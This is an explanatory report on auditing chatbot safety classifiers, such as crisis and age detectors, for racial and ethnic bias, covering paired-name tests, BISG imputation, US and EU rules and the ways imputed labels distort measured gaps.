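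OpenAI applied the idea to ChatGPT in 2024. Its researchers took real requests, generated answers for users with different names, and used a language model to check the differences for harmful stereotypes, so that people did not have to read private chats. They found no difference in overall quality between groups of names. Fewer than 1% of the differences in the answers reflected a harmful stereotype, although the rate was higher for older models and open-ended tasks such as writing a story. In one example, a user asked for simple "ECE" projects. The answer was about early childhood education when the user had a woman's name, and about electrical and computer engineering when the user had a man's.

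The study is now mainly of historical interest because OpenAI has replaced the models. It covered only English-language chats and names common in the United States. The language model agreed with human raters less often about race than about gender. But a provider could use the same design to test a crisis detector by attaching different names to the same disclosure and counting how often the detector flags each version.

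Suppose the provider does this with 1,000 pairs, and the detector flags 40 disclosures only under a name typical of group B and 25 only under a name typical of group A. Pairs in which the detector treats both versions alike don't affect the gap, so the comparison depends on these 65. If the names had no effect, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 8% of the time, so the provider should test more pairs before concluding anything. It should also send some prompts twice under the same name, because a language model can give different answers to identical requests.

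Auditors can test a detector without knowing which users are at risk by giving it two versions of a disclosure that differ only in a sign of group membership, such as the user's name. If it flags only one version, it has treated equally serious messages differently. The test doesn't show which decision was wrong or how often real users are affected. A safeguard that never receives the user's name will also pass a name test, but it may still wrongly flag one group more often, for example because it treats late-night use as a warning sign and more of that group's members work night shifts.

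The cue can convey more than the provider intends. A first name may suggest a social class or a generation as well as an ethnicity, and a sentence rewritten in another dialect may become more or less blunt. Providers can reduce these problems by using many names for each group and having native speakers check the wording. The share of the prompt written in the dialect also matters, as Haq and Saldías's test showed.

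### How BISG works

Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) uses a person's surname and where they live to estimate the probability that they belong to each racial or ethnic group. Health researchers in the United States developed it to study unequal care when medical records did not include race. It needs two kinds of census table. One gives the share of people with each surname who belong to each group, and the other gives the number of people from each group who live in each area.

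For someone with a given surname, Bayes' rule gives the probability of belonging to a group once the area is also known:

P(group | surname, area) = P(group | surname) × P(area | group, surname) / P(area | surname)

The vertical bar means "given". The denominator is the same for every group, so it only makes the probabilities add up to 1. The difficulty is P(area | group, surname), the share of a group's members with that surname who live in that area, because the standard census tables don't contain it. BISG replaces it with P(area | group), the share of the whole group who live there:

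P(group | surname, area) = P(group | surname) × P(area | group) / (sum of the same product over all groups)

The replacement is valid only if, within each group, knowing a person's surname doesn't help predict where they live.

Suppose 60% of people with a user's surname belong to group B and 40% to group A. The user's area is home to 0.02% of everyone in group B and 0.005% of everyone in group A.

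- For group B, the product is 0.60 × 0.0002 = 0.00012.
- For group A, it is 0.40 × 0.00005 = 0.00002.
- The probability of group B is 0.00012 / (0.00012 + 0.00002), or 86%.

The same calculation is quicker with odds. The surname gives odds of 1.5 to 1 for group B, and members of group B are four times as likely as members of group A to live in the area, so the odds become 6 to 1.

It is easy to put each group's share of the area's residents into the formula by mistake. If the country has 10 million people in group A and 1 million in group B, and the area has 500 residents from A and 200 from B, those shares are 71% and 29%. Using them would lower the user's probability of being in group B from 60% to 38%. This is wrong because the surname figure already takes account of group B's small size. The area is evidence for group B, since B's share there is about three times its national share of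 9%.

The independence assumption often fails, as Xin and colleagues note, partly because relatives who share a surname tend to live near one another. If a large extended family from group A lived in this area, 0.02% of the group A members with this surname might live there, the same share as in group B. Living in the area would then not change the probability of belonging to group A, which would remain 60%, but BISG would give 86% to every member of that family.

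A variant called BIFSG adds the first name and also assumes that, within each group, it is independent of surname and area. If the user's first name is twice as common in group B as in group A, the odds rise to 12 to 1 and the probability to 92%. But when Osoba and colleagues compared the estimates with LinkedIn members' own answers, first names brought no meaningful improvement. Leaving out the area slightly improved the overall fit but made the estimates worse for smaller groups.

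If a user has an estimated 0.86 probability of being in group B and 0.14 of being in group A, an auditor can assign them entirely to B or count them as 0.86 of a person in B and 0.14 in A. With either method, errors in the labels can distort the measured gap between the groups.

### Missing surnames and missing tables

Banks know their customers' legal names and home addresses, but a chatbot provider may have only an email address and a nickname. If the user talks to the model through another company's app, the provider may have neither. In the example, the surname alone gives a probability of 60% and the area alone gives 29%, so losing either input weakens the estimate considerably. An IP address usually locates someone only roughly, often to a city, which is much less useful for estimating ethnicity than a neighbourhood.

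Users who provide a full name and a billing address are mostly paying customers, so an audit limited to them would leave out most free users, as well as teenagers without a bank card. BISG also works less well for some ages than others, according to research that Osoba and colleagues cite. This is a particular problem for an age safeguard because the safeguard's mistakes are likely to concentrate among people close to 18, and young Americans are more ethnically mixed than the whole population in the census tables.

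The groups in those tables may not be the ones an audit needs to compare. LinkedIn's version has six: White, Black, Hispanic, American Indian or Alaska Native, Asian or Pacific Islander, and multiple. US statistics have traditionally counted people of Middle Eastern origin as White, so BISG can't show whether a safeguard treats Arab Americans worse than other users in that group. The open safety models' results in Arabic are a reason to check. BISG also can't identify people who write in African American English, are transgender or have a disability.

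Many countries lack suitable tables. The French and German censuses don't record race or ethnicity. The British census records ethnicity by area, but Britain has no public table linking ethnicity to surnames, as the United States does. Where surnames are rare or are weak indicators of ethnicity, even perfect records would not help much. LinkedIn limits its race measurements to the United States for this reason and excludes residents of some states because of local privacy laws.

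### US rules on imputed labels

American regulators have argued for more than a decade about imputed labels in lending, insurance and hiring. The rules they produced are the closest available precedents for auditing a chatbot's age or crisis safeguard, though none was written for that purpose.

In December 2013, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and the Justice Department ordered Ally Bank to pay $80 million to borrowers over discriminatory pricing of car loans. Ally let car dealers raise the interest rate it had set, and the agencies found that Black, Hispanic and Asian borrowers paid larger markups on average than white borrowers. Because Ally had no record of borrowers' race, the agencies had estimated it. By 2016, there had also been cases against Honda's and Toyota's lending arms and Fifth Third Bank.

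Lenders and their supporters attacked the method. A 2014 study for a lenders' trade association reported that BISG overstated racial gaps, and in 2015 the Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee published a report with "junk science" in its title. An average can be accurate despite many errors about individuals if they are small and balanced, but the agencies also had to decide which borrowers would receive money, which made those errors more serious. Congress cancelled the bureau's guidance on this kind of car lending in 2018.

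The bureau had published its method in a 2014 paper. It tested BISG on mortgage applicants, whose race lenders must record, and found that surname and area together predicted race better than either did alone. This was evidence about the labels, but it did not settle the dispute, because a method can label most people correctly and still give the wrong estimate of the gap between groups.

Insurance regulators later proposed using imputation. Colorado passed a law in 2021 against unfair discrimination by insurers that use outside consumer data. Xin and colleagues describe the yearly tests that the state's insurance division proposed for life insurers in September 2023. Insurers would estimate applicants' race with BIFSG, then compare approvals and premiums between groups, holding constant policy type and size, age, gender and tobacco use. If they found a statistically significant gap above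 a set size, they would test each outside data source.

In June 2024, the life insurers' trade association proposed a more flexible version, which would also hold the model's own output constant. That change could hide bias in the model. Suppose a biased model gives group B higher risk scores, and the insurer sets each premium directly from the score. Applicants with equal scores then pay equal premiums, so the test finds no gap, however unfair the scores are.

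In Insurance Circular Letter No. 7, issued in July 2024, New York's insurance regulator encourages insurers to measure whether their underwriting or pricing disproportionately harms protected groups. It does not expect them to collect more data on race to do so. They can infer group membership using "accepted statistical methodologies" of their choice.

In hiring, by contrast, New York City's guidance bars auditors from using imputed or inferred demographic data. The guidance covers the independent bias audits that Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires of employers that use automated hiring tools. Employers can ask applicants to state their race voluntarily, whereas lenders are generally barred from asking, so the city had less reason to accept estimates. Applicants who don't answer are left out of the comparison, although the published summary must give their number. Coley and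 colleagues' suicide study showed that the people left out of an audit may be the ones who most need it.

### The 2026 change to Regulation B

The CFPB's new version of Regulation B, published on 22 April 2026 and effective from 21 July, removed the effects test that had given lenders a reason to look for unintended disparities. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office, reports that the bureau expects lenders to spend less on monitoring, training and litigation, but that the bureau had no data to estimate the savings. The bureau also acknowledged that some consumers may lose legal protection.

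Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act still prohibits intentional discrimination, including deliberately using a neutral criterion as a stand-in for race. An audit with imputed labels finds differences in outcomes but cannot establish intent by itself, so it is now much less important under this law. It could still prompt an investigation that uncovers intent, and the revised Regulation B does not stop lenders from testing themselves. Lenders are still restricted in asking applicants about race, so those that don't use the self-testing exception must impute race to run an audit.

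Other laws still cover unintended discrimination. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which protects mortgage borrowers, covers it. The housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own regulation on the subject, but the Court based its decision on the Act itself. For credit cards and car loans, the National Consumer Law Center points to state law. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that practices with a discriminatory effect may be unlawful there, and California, Illinois, Massachusetts and New Jersey also have strong statutes.

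Two lawsuits challenge the new rule. Two non-profit groups and two companies filed the first in Washington, DC, on 27 May 2026. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026), one of the companies, BLDS, does statistical analysis for financial institutions and others, and the other, SolasAI, develops software. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and the last written arguments are due on 12 January 2027. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) expects the losing side to appeal and thinks the Supreme Court may well agree with the bureau.

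*Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and an association of community developers filed the second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October. NCLC is one of the organisations representing them, so it reads the rule as an opponent. The rule remains in force as of early December.

### Article 4a of the EU's AI Act

The EU made it easier to look for bias lawfully while the United States was removing a reason to look for it. Ethnicity is special category data, and under the Court of Justice's rulings an estimate of it probably is too. The original AI Act let only providers of high-risk systems process such data to find and correct bias. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added Article 4a, which took effect on 27 July 2026 and extends the permission to companies that deploy high-risk systems and to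 providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models.

A chatbot safeguard that works from text is probably not high-risk, so its provider would rely on the extension. The processing must be strictly necessary to detect and correct bias that is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. A crisis detector that misses more people in one ethnic group could meet that test. Six further conditions apply:

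- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- The provider limits reuse of the data technically and protects them with state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, and the provider controls and documents that access strictly.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
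- Its records explain why it needed these data and why other data would not have been enough.

The first condition affects the choice of method. Paired prompts can be entirely synthetic, so a provider that only wants to know whether a detector reacts to names should use them instead of processing data about its users' ethnicity. A provider that wants to know whether the detector misses real users in one group more often has a much better case for processing sensitive data, but a regulator could still ask why it inferred everyone's ethnicity when a survey of volunteers might have been enough.

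The ban on access by other parties complicates independent auditing because, read literally, it could exclude the trusted third party that would hold demographic data for several companies. A provider might argue that an auditor working under its instructions is not another party, but Article 4a doesn't settle the point. The deletion rule also makes it harder to check a year later whether a correction has worked for the same users.

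A recital in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the same law, describes detecting and correcting bias as a substantial public interest, which links Article 4a to an exception in the GDPR. The rest of the GDPR still applies, so the provider also needs an ordinary legal basis. The permission covers only the audit, so it doesn't supply the legal basis a crisis detector may lack for inferring users' mental health. For systems that are not high-risk, the extension creates no duty to test, so a provider that doesn't want to know whether its system is biased can still choose not to test it.

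### LinkedIn's encrypted audit

LinkedIn has built a system that measures racial gaps without assigning any member to a racial category. It combines BISG estimates with self-reports from about 6% of US members. LinkedIn computes a set of probabilities for each member when a test runs and deletes them afterwards.

An audit can estimate the gap between two groups from each user's probability of belonging to them. For example, three users have an 86%, 50% and 10% chance of belonging to group B, and only the first was wrongly flagged. The estimated rate of wrongful flags for group B is 0.86 / (0.86 + 0.50 + 0.10), or 59%. For group A it is 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.50 + 0.90), or 9%. A real estimate needs far more than three users, but the calculation is the same.

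LinkedIn divides the work between the responsible AI team, which has the race probabilities, and the product team, which has the results of the AI system under test. Osoba and colleagues describe how the probabilities and results are combined.

1. The responsible AI team randomly changes about 5% of the self-reports, so that nobody can be sure that a particular answer is genuine. It also lowers very high probabilities slightly, to make self-reports harder to distinguish from BISG estimates.
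2. Both teams encrypt the member identifiers with a method that gives the same result whichever team's key comes first. They can then match their rows without revealing the identifiers, which they delete after matching.
3. The product team encrypts its results with a method that allows addition and multiplication by known numbers while the data stay encrypted. The responsible AI team multiplies each encrypted result by the race probabilities and adds them up.
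4. The product team decrypts only the totals and divides them to get an average for each group.

Neither team sees a member's identity, race probabilities and test result together. LinkedIn also requires legal approval and a minimum group size. Otherwise, someone could run the same test with and without one member and work out that member's data from the difference.

The claim that no member is assigned a race is true only in a narrow sense. The responsible AI team briefly holds each member's identifier beside the probabilities. An 86% chance of being Black is still an inference about a person's race, and European law would probably treat it as one. The system's main achievement is that it leaves no table of races for someone to steal or use for another purpose.

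LinkedIn has published two results from the system. In a tool that ranks members, it found no sign that Black, Hispanic and Native American members, taken together, were ranked unfairly in the top six places. Combining the groups made the test more sensitive, but opposite errors for two of them could cancel out. In a tool that recommends items, the uncertainty ranges for all six groups overlapped, which LinkedIn counts as low bias. This standard is lenient because two ranges can overlap even when the difference between the groups is statistically significant. Every group also scored below 80% of the average for the full test data, probably because LinkedIn had excluded members outside the United States and in some states. The people in the audit may therefore not have been representative of the tool's users.

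One of LinkedIn's measures needs a change before a safeguard provider uses it. It divides the number of people wrongly flagged by the total number in the group, including those flagged correctly. Suppose an age safeguard wrongly flags 10% of adults in each of two groups, but minors make up 8% of one group and 16% of the other. LinkedIn's measure would give 9.2% and 8.4%, a gap caused only by the different shares of minors. Dividing by the number of adults in each group removes this gap, but the provider then needs to know who the adults are.

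A chatbot provider that doesn't have its users' surnames and addresses could not reproduce the BISG half of the system. It could still use the encryption with self-reports alone, and users might be more willing to answer if the company could show that their answers would never appear beside their chats.

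## How imputed labels distort the measured gap

Auditors commonly use one of two methods to estimate a gap from each user's probability of belonging to each group. The thresholded estimator gives each person a single label, usually the most likely group. Some auditors assign a label only if its probability is above a cut-off, such as 80%, and leave everyone else out. The weighted estimator, which LinkedIn's audit uses, counts each person partly in every group. Chen and colleagues showed that both methods can give the wrong gap even if the probabilities are correct and the audit covers millions of people.

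### One set of data, three possible gaps

Suppose 20,000 users have proved they are adults, and an auditor knows which of them the age safeguard flagged as minors. The auditor's only proxy for whether a user belongs to group A or group B is where the user lives. Half live in the North, where 70% of adults belong to group A and 30% to group B. The other half live in the South, where the shares are reversed. The safeguard wrongly flagged 9.5% of the adults in the North and 15.5% of those in the South.

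Assigning everyone to their most likely group counts all residents of the North as group A and all residents of the South as group B, which gives a gap of 6 percentage points. Weighting the two areas' rates instead gives group A a rate of 0.7 × 9.5% + 0.3 × 15.5%, or 11.3%, and group B a rate of 13.7%, so the gap is 2.4 points. The true gap depends on which residents of each area the safeguard flagged, and the auditor can't see that. Each pattern in this table fits the data.

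| Whom the safeguard wrongly flags | True rate, A | True rate, B | True gap (B minus A) | Gap by likeliest group | Gap by weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both groups equally within each area** | 11.3% | 13.7% | 2.4 | 6 | 2.4 |
| **5% of A and 20% of B in both areas** | 5% | 20% | 15 | 6 | 2.4 |
| **More of A than of B in each area, by 5 points** | 13.4% | 11.6% | −1.8 | 6 | 2.4 |

The safeguard might treat neighbours from both groups alike but flag more people in the South because a large hospital there has many night-shift workers. Weighting then gives the right gap, while labelling each person with their likeliest group more than doubles it. If the safeguard instead reacts to something about group B, such as a dialect, both methods badly understate the gap. If members of group A are flagged more often than their neighbours from group B, an auditor using either method would conclude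 that the safeguard is harsher on B when it is actually harsher on A.

Chen and colleagues give two similar examples about loans. In the first, a bank approves everyone in a high-income area and nobody in a low-income area. The true gap in approval rates is 40 points. Labelling each person with their likeliest group gives a gap of 100 points, while weighting gives 40. In the second, the bank approves the disadvantaged group slightly more often than the other group in each area. The true gap is 10 points, but likeliest-group labels give 46 and weighting gives about 18.

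### The weighted estimator's bias

Chen and colleagues derived a formula for the weighted estimator's error. For each adult, let *Y* be 1 if the safeguard wrongly flagged them and 0 otherwise, and let *Z* be the proxy, such as a surname and an area. The weighted rate for group *u* is:

weighted rate = sum of P(*u* | *Z*) × *Y* over all adults / sum of P(*u* | *Z*) over all adults

The derivation has three steps, in which E means an average over all adults and P(*u*) is the group's share of them.

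1. With enough people, the weighted rate approaches E[P(*u* | *Z*) × E(*Y* | *Z*)] / P(*u*). Everyone with the same proxy value therefore contributes that value's average rate of wrong flags, whatever their true group.
2. Let *M* be 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. The true rate is E[*M* × *Y*] / P(*u*), which equals E[E(*M* × *Y* | *Z*)] / P(*u*).
3. P(*u* | *Z*) is the average of *M* among people with the same proxy value. Subtracting the true rate from the weighted rate therefore leaves, for each proxy value, the product of two averages minus the average of the product. That is minus the covariance of *M* and *Y*.

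The result is:

weighted rate − true rate = −E[Cov(*M*, *Y* | *Z*)] / P(*u*)

The covariance is positive if the safeguard flags members of the group more often than other people with the same proxy value. In the example where it flags 5% of A and 20% of B, the covariance for group B in the North is 0.3 × (20% − 9.5%), or 3.15 points. In the South it is 0.7 × (20% − 15.5%), also 3.15 points. Dividing by group B's share of one half gives 6.3 points, so the weighted rate for B is 13.7% instead of 20%. The weighted rate for A is 6.3 points too high, so the measured gap is 2.4 points instead of 15.

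Weighting understates a gap when members of the worse-treated group fare worse than people from the other group who share their surname and area, and overstates it when they fare better. If group membership makes no difference among people with the same surname and area, the weighted gap is correct.

That last condition holds if the proxy includes everything the decision depends on. An age safeguard that relies on topics and hours of use will rarely meet it in an audit based on surnames and addresses. Weighting is also least reliable where an auditor most needs it. Kwegyir-Aggrey, Durvasula and colleagues (2024), in *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved*, point out that if lenders approve Black applicants less often than comparable white applicants, weighting necessarily under-reports the gap. (They reprint the formula without its minus sign, so anyone who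 wants to use it should take it from Chen and colleagues.)

### Why the cut-off matters

A higher cut-off makes the remaining labels more accurate, but it also changes who is in the comparison, so it may not give a better measure of the gap.

Suppose group B makes up 90%, 60% and 10% of the adults in three equally large areas, and the safeguard wrongly flags 20%, 10% and 5% of the adults in those areas, whatever their group. The true gap between the groups' wrongful flag rates is 7.8 points. With a cut-off of 50%, the auditor labels everyone, gets 80% of the labels right and finds a gap of 10 points. With a cut-off of 80%, the auditor drops the mixed area and gets 90% of the labels right, but finds a gap of 15 points. The estimate gets worse despite the more accurate labels because only the most segregated areas are left.

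Chen and colleagues found this pattern in about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, which include applicants' reported race. Their only proxy for race was the applicant's census tract, because the public data omit surnames. Raising the cut-off from 50% to 90% increased the share of applicants without a label from 6.5% to 63%. Black and Hispanic applicants in areas where their own group predominated had lower approval rates than those elsewhere, so approval rates estimated from labelled applicants were too low for both groups. The thresholded method therefore overstated the gap with white applicants, generally by more at higher cut-offs.

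Weighting understated the same gap because most people lived in areas where lenders approved white applicants more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbours. For Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, the thresholded method could err in either direction, and weighting was nearly right.

Chen and colleagues think the concentration of labels in segregated areas largely explains why earlier studies of lending found that BISG exaggerated racial gaps. They don't recommend a low cut-off as a fix. It did better on the mortgage data only because two errors partly cancelled out, which might not happen in another audit.

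Labels also make group counts inaccurate, which matters to an auditor who wants to know how many people a safeguard has harmed. In an area where everyone has a 30% chance of belonging to group B, the likeliest-group rule assigns nobody to B. *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction* (Dong, Schein and colleagues, 2024) examines a commercial voter file that uses this rule. In North Carolina, the file's count of African-American voters was 28.2% below the number who reported that race. Errors in the probabilities accounted for 16.3 points of the shortfall, and turning them into labels accounted for the other 11.9. An 80% cut-off made the undercount worse.

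Dong and colleagues also proved that the likeliest-group rule can miscount groups even when the probabilities are correct, unless the model identifies everyone perfectly. They developed a labeling method that matches the expected group totals with almost no loss of accuracy. But the gap can still be wrong when the totals are correct. In the example with two areas, the likeliest-group rule assigns exactly 10,000 people to each group, the true number, and still gets the gap wrong in all three cases.

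### How mixing shrinks a gap

Xin and colleagues examined what happens when an auditor uses likeliest-group labels in a regression, the usual tool in tests of lending and insurance. Without other variables, the regression simply compares the groups' averages. People from other groups end up under each label, so the average for an imputed group is a mixture of the true groups' averages:

average for imputed group *j* = sum over true groups *k* of (share of people labelled *j* who belong to *k*) × (average for *k*)

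This holds if mislabelled people have the same average outcome as the rest of their true group. The shares come from the labels' confusion matrix. Xin and colleagues calculated one for 1.85 million North Carolina voters, using each voter's surname, first name and area to find their most likely group.

| Labelled as | Truly Asian | Truly Black | Truly Hispanic | Truly other | Truly white | Share of labels that were right |
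|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Asian** | 17,907 | 448 | 380 | 6,298 | 1,815 | 66.7% |
| **Black** | 1,836 | 280,480 | 3,983 | 11,346 | 82,036 | 73.9% |
| **Hispanic** | 1,087 | 2,765 | 74,506 | 6,997 | 15,313 | 74.0% |
| **Other** | 4,089 | 10,060 | 2,496 | 7,327 | 12,737 | 20.0% |
| **White** | 6,533 | 140,072 | 12,409 | 22,671 | 1,126,267 | 86.1% |

The last column, which Xin and colleagues call accuracy, shows how many of the people given each label actually belonged to that group. Of the people labelled Black, 73.9% were Black, but the method correctly labelled only 65% of Black voters (280,480 of 433,825) and labelled another 32% white. For white voters, the share correctly labelled was higher than the column's figure, at 91% compared with 86.1%.

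The study's outcome was the average monthly car insurance premium for a standard driver of the voter's age and gender in the voter's ZIP code. By reported race, Black voters' average was $2.66 above white voters'. Among people labelled Black, the white voters mixed in lower the average to $2.08 above the true white average. Among people labelled white, the Black voters and others mixed in raise the average by $0.37. Mixing alone would reduce the gap to 2.08 − 0.37, or $1.71.

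| Gap with white voters | Reported race | Mixing alone | Imputed race |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Asian** | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |
| **Black** | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| **Hispanic** | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| **Other** | $2.53 | $1.33 | $2.93 |

Mixing groups under one label reduced the measured gap by about 18% for Asian voters and 36% for Black voters, even though a smaller share of the Asian labels were correct. Most people wrongly labelled Asian came from the "other" group, whose premiums were similar to those of Asian voters, whereas most people wrongly labelled Black were white. The share of correct labels is therefore a poor guide to the distortion, which depends on which groups the method confuses.

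Xin and colleagues also proved that mixing reduces the overall variation between groups if mislabelling is balanced, meaning that as many people move from group A to group B as from B to A. They describe the errors between Black and white voters as roughly balanced, which seems generous because the method labelled 140,072 Black voters white but only 82,036 white voters Black. The proof therefore doesn't strictly apply to these data, though mixing did shrink all four gaps.

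*Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (Kurbucz, 2026) shows more generally that turning probabilities into labels can distort some comparisons between groups far more than others, so an auditor can't correct them all by multiplying by the same factor. The labels also make the results look too certain. In one simulation, labeling each person with their most likely group produced confidence intervals 39% narrower than the correct ones, and these contained the true value only 1% of the time. Adding more people makes this worse, because the intervals narrow around the wrong number.

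### How neighbourhood errors enlarge a gap

Imputed labels can also make a gap look larger than it is. When Xin and colleagues used imputed race, the North Carolina gap for Black voters grew to $3.42, about 29% more than the true gap and twice what mixing alone would give. An auditor therefore can't treat every measured gap as a minimum, as they could if mixing were the only problem.

The extra gap comes from mislabelled people whose premiums differ from their own group's average. The method uses the area as evidence of race, so a white voter in a mostly Black ZIP code is more likely to be labelled Black than a white voter elsewhere. Premiums in that ZIP code may also be higher. A Black voter in a mostly white area may be labelled white and have a lower premium. The measured gap then partly reflects differences in premiums between areas, as in the mortgage data.

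Xin and colleagues tested this explanation across 100 ZIP codes. Among ZIP codes of equal size, those with 100 more Black voters tended to have about 122 more people labelled Black, so the labels exaggerated the differences between areas. Black voters in ZIP codes with unusually large Black populations also had higher premiums than Black voters in general. After the researchers accounted for each area's racial make-up, income, poverty and unemployment, the remaining labelling errors were still related to premiums, though the evidence was fairly weak for Black voters.

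Controlling for age and gender didn't remove the distortion. With those controls, the gap for Black voters was $2.55 using reported race and $3.26 using imputed race. Adding income, poverty and unemployment in the ZIP code reduced these figures to $1.74 and $2.27, so the imputed gap was still about 30% too large. For Asian and Hispanic voters, the reported and imputed gaps were nearly equal after either set of controls.

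For Hispanic voters, the two distortions nearly cancelled out even before any controls. Mixing reduced the gap from $3.55 to $2.52, and neighbourhood errors brought it back up to $3.32. An auditor who checked the method only on Hispanic voters would have thought it worked well.

Neighbourhood probably matters more in these data than in most safeguards. The researchers assigned everyone of the same age and gender in a ZIP code the same premium, based on a driver with a clean record and a 2017 Honda Accord. A chatbot safeguard doesn't set its flags by ZIP code, but its signals can still vary by area, as with the hospital's night-shift workers.

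### Advertising audits that miss real skew

A company may give outside auditors only totals, which is even less information than the auditors in these examples have. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) examines this problem in online advertising. Earlier audits had found that Facebook's software delivered job and housing ads unevenly by race and gender, even when the advertiser targeted everyone equally.

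In these audits, researchers run two ads at the same time for the same audience and compare the share of Black people among those who saw each ad. This cancels out influences that affect both ads equally, such as who is online. Where voter files don't record race, the researchers have to infer it.

Imana and colleagues proved that if the platform delivers both ads evenly, errors in the inferred race don't create a false difference. If delivery of one ad is skewed, the errors always make the skew look smaller, because the people labelled Black include many white people, to whom the platform shows the ad at the rate for white people. The researchers had expected that errors could also exaggerate the skew.

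Labelling errors can make the measured gap much smaller than the real one. In a sample of 100,000 North Carolina voters, with a 50% cut-off, about 47% of the people BISG labelled Black were white, and about 14% of those it labelled white were Black. Suppose the platform shows a job ad to Black people at 80% of the normal rate and to white people at 120%. In an evenly split audience, Black people then make up 40% of those who see the ad instead of 50%, a skew of 10 points. With those error rates, the auditor would measure a skew of only about 3.3 points.

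In a small audit, such a difference can easily look like chance. In simulations with an audience of 10,000, of whom about 650 saw each ad, audits with inferred race missed true skews of about 4 to 13 points that audits with true race detected. Larger audiences and higher cut-offs narrowed this range but made the audience more expensive to assemble.

The researchers' adjustment starts from error rates measured on people whose race is known. The platform reports how many people labelled Black and how many labelled white saw the ad. The auditor can use these two counts to solve for the overall delivery rate and the skew. The auditor then estimates how many viewers were truly Black or white and repeats the statistical test. In the simulations, the adjusted test detected the skews that the unadjusted one missed.

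The adjustment has a weakness that Imana and colleagues partly acknowledge. It allows for the expected number of labelling errors but not for uncertainty about that number. It also enlarges chance differences as well as real ones, and the test doesn't account for this, so the test could report a skew where there is none. Anyone adopting the adjustment should first try it on many simulated audits with no skew and count how often the test reports one.

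The proof also assumes that the platform's skew depends on people's true race and not on anything related to the labelling errors. If the platform showed an ad less often in mostly Black neighbourhoods, whatever the viewer's race, labels based on neighbourhood could exaggerate the skew, as they exaggerated the gaps in mortgages and insurance. The conclusion that errors only hide bias therefore doesn't apply to every audit.

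### When label errors are related to being flagged

Imputed labels can be right for nearly everyone and still make the measured gap misleading if their errors are correlated with who gets flagged. Dialect could cause this in a chatbot audit, because a detector may wrongly flag people who write in African American English more often, and those people may also be easier or harder than other Black users to recognize as Black from a surname and address.

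Suppose a service has 1,000 Black users and 9,000 white users, all harmless. Of the Black users, 400 write in African American English, and the detector flags 20% of them. It flags 5% of everyone else. The true flag rates are 11% for Black users and 5% for white users, so the gap is 6 percentage points. For simplicity, assume the imputation method never labels a white user Black.

| | Dialect users easier to identify | Dialect users harder to identify |
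|---|---|---|
| **Dialect users labelled Black** | 90% | 50% |
| **Other Black users labelled Black** | 50% | 90% |
| **Labels that are right, all users** | 96.6% | 97.4% |
| **Measured gap (true gap 6 points)** | 8.1 points | 3.7 points |

Dialect users might be easier to identify as Black if more of them live in mostly Black areas. The people labelled Black then include too many of the people the detector treats worst, so the gap looks too large. If dialect users are harder to identify, many wrongly flagged Black users count as white, so the gap looks too small. More than 96% of the labels are right in both cases, and the method with slightly more accurate labels has a slightly larger error in the measured gap.

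Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues observed a related problem in real data on about 1.5 million mortgage applicants in five states. BISG probabilities can be accurate for the population as a whole but less accurate among people with a particular outcome, such as those who received a loan. Using BISG without surnames, the researchers got especially poor estimates of approval rates for Black and Hispanic applicants. The estimates improved greatly when the researchers also used the loan decision and other loan details to predict race.

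An auditor should therefore check the labels separately for flagged and unflagged users, using a sample of people who reported their own group. In the example where dialect users are easier to identify, the method correctly labels 79% of the flagged Black users but only 64% of the unflagged ones. Where they are harder to identify, the figures are 61% and 76%. Either difference would give the auditor reason not to trust the measured gap, but the overall accuracy would not.

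## Bounding and correcting the gap

An auditor who knows how often the imputed labels are wrong can try to correct the measured gap with simple algebra. Sometimes this works, but it can also turn a fairly accurate figure into a bad one, and the auditor can't tell which has happened from the labels and flags alone.

Suppose 1,000,000 chatbot users have proved that they are adults. An auditor wants to know whether the age safeguard wrongly put members of group B in the teenage version more often than members of group A, and has inferred each user's group from surname and address. Of the 800,000 people labelled A, 10% actually belong to B, and of the 200,000 labelled B, 30% actually belong to A. Group A therefore has 780,000 true members and group B has 220,000. The safeguard wrongly flagged 4% of A's true members and 8% of B's, so the true gap is 4 percentage points.

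The auditor sees only the rates for the labelled groups, which mix the two true rates:

- Labelled A: 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 8% = 4.4%
- Labelled B: 0.3 × 4% + 0.7 × 8% = 6.8%

The measured gap is 2.4 points. True members of B make up 70% of the people labelled B and 10% of those labelled A. Those shares differ by 60 percentage points, so the measured gap is 0.6 times the true one, and dividing 2.4 by 0.6 gives the true gap of 4 points.

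### When the correction backfires

The division works only if the safeguard treats mislabelled people like the rest of their true group. Suppose it flags 10% of the B members labelled B but only 4% of those labelled A, perhaps because more of the correctly labelled members live near a hospital and use the chatbot after night shifts. The table shows this case and its reverse. The safeguard flags 4% of group A throughout, and all figures are in percentage points.

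| Share of B wrongly flagged | True gap | Gap between labels | Divided by 0.6 | Weighted estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **8%, whatever the label** | 4.0 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| **10% if labelled B, 4% if labelled A** | 3.8 | 4.2 | 7.0 | 2.3 |
| **6% if labelled B, 12% if labelled A** | 4.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

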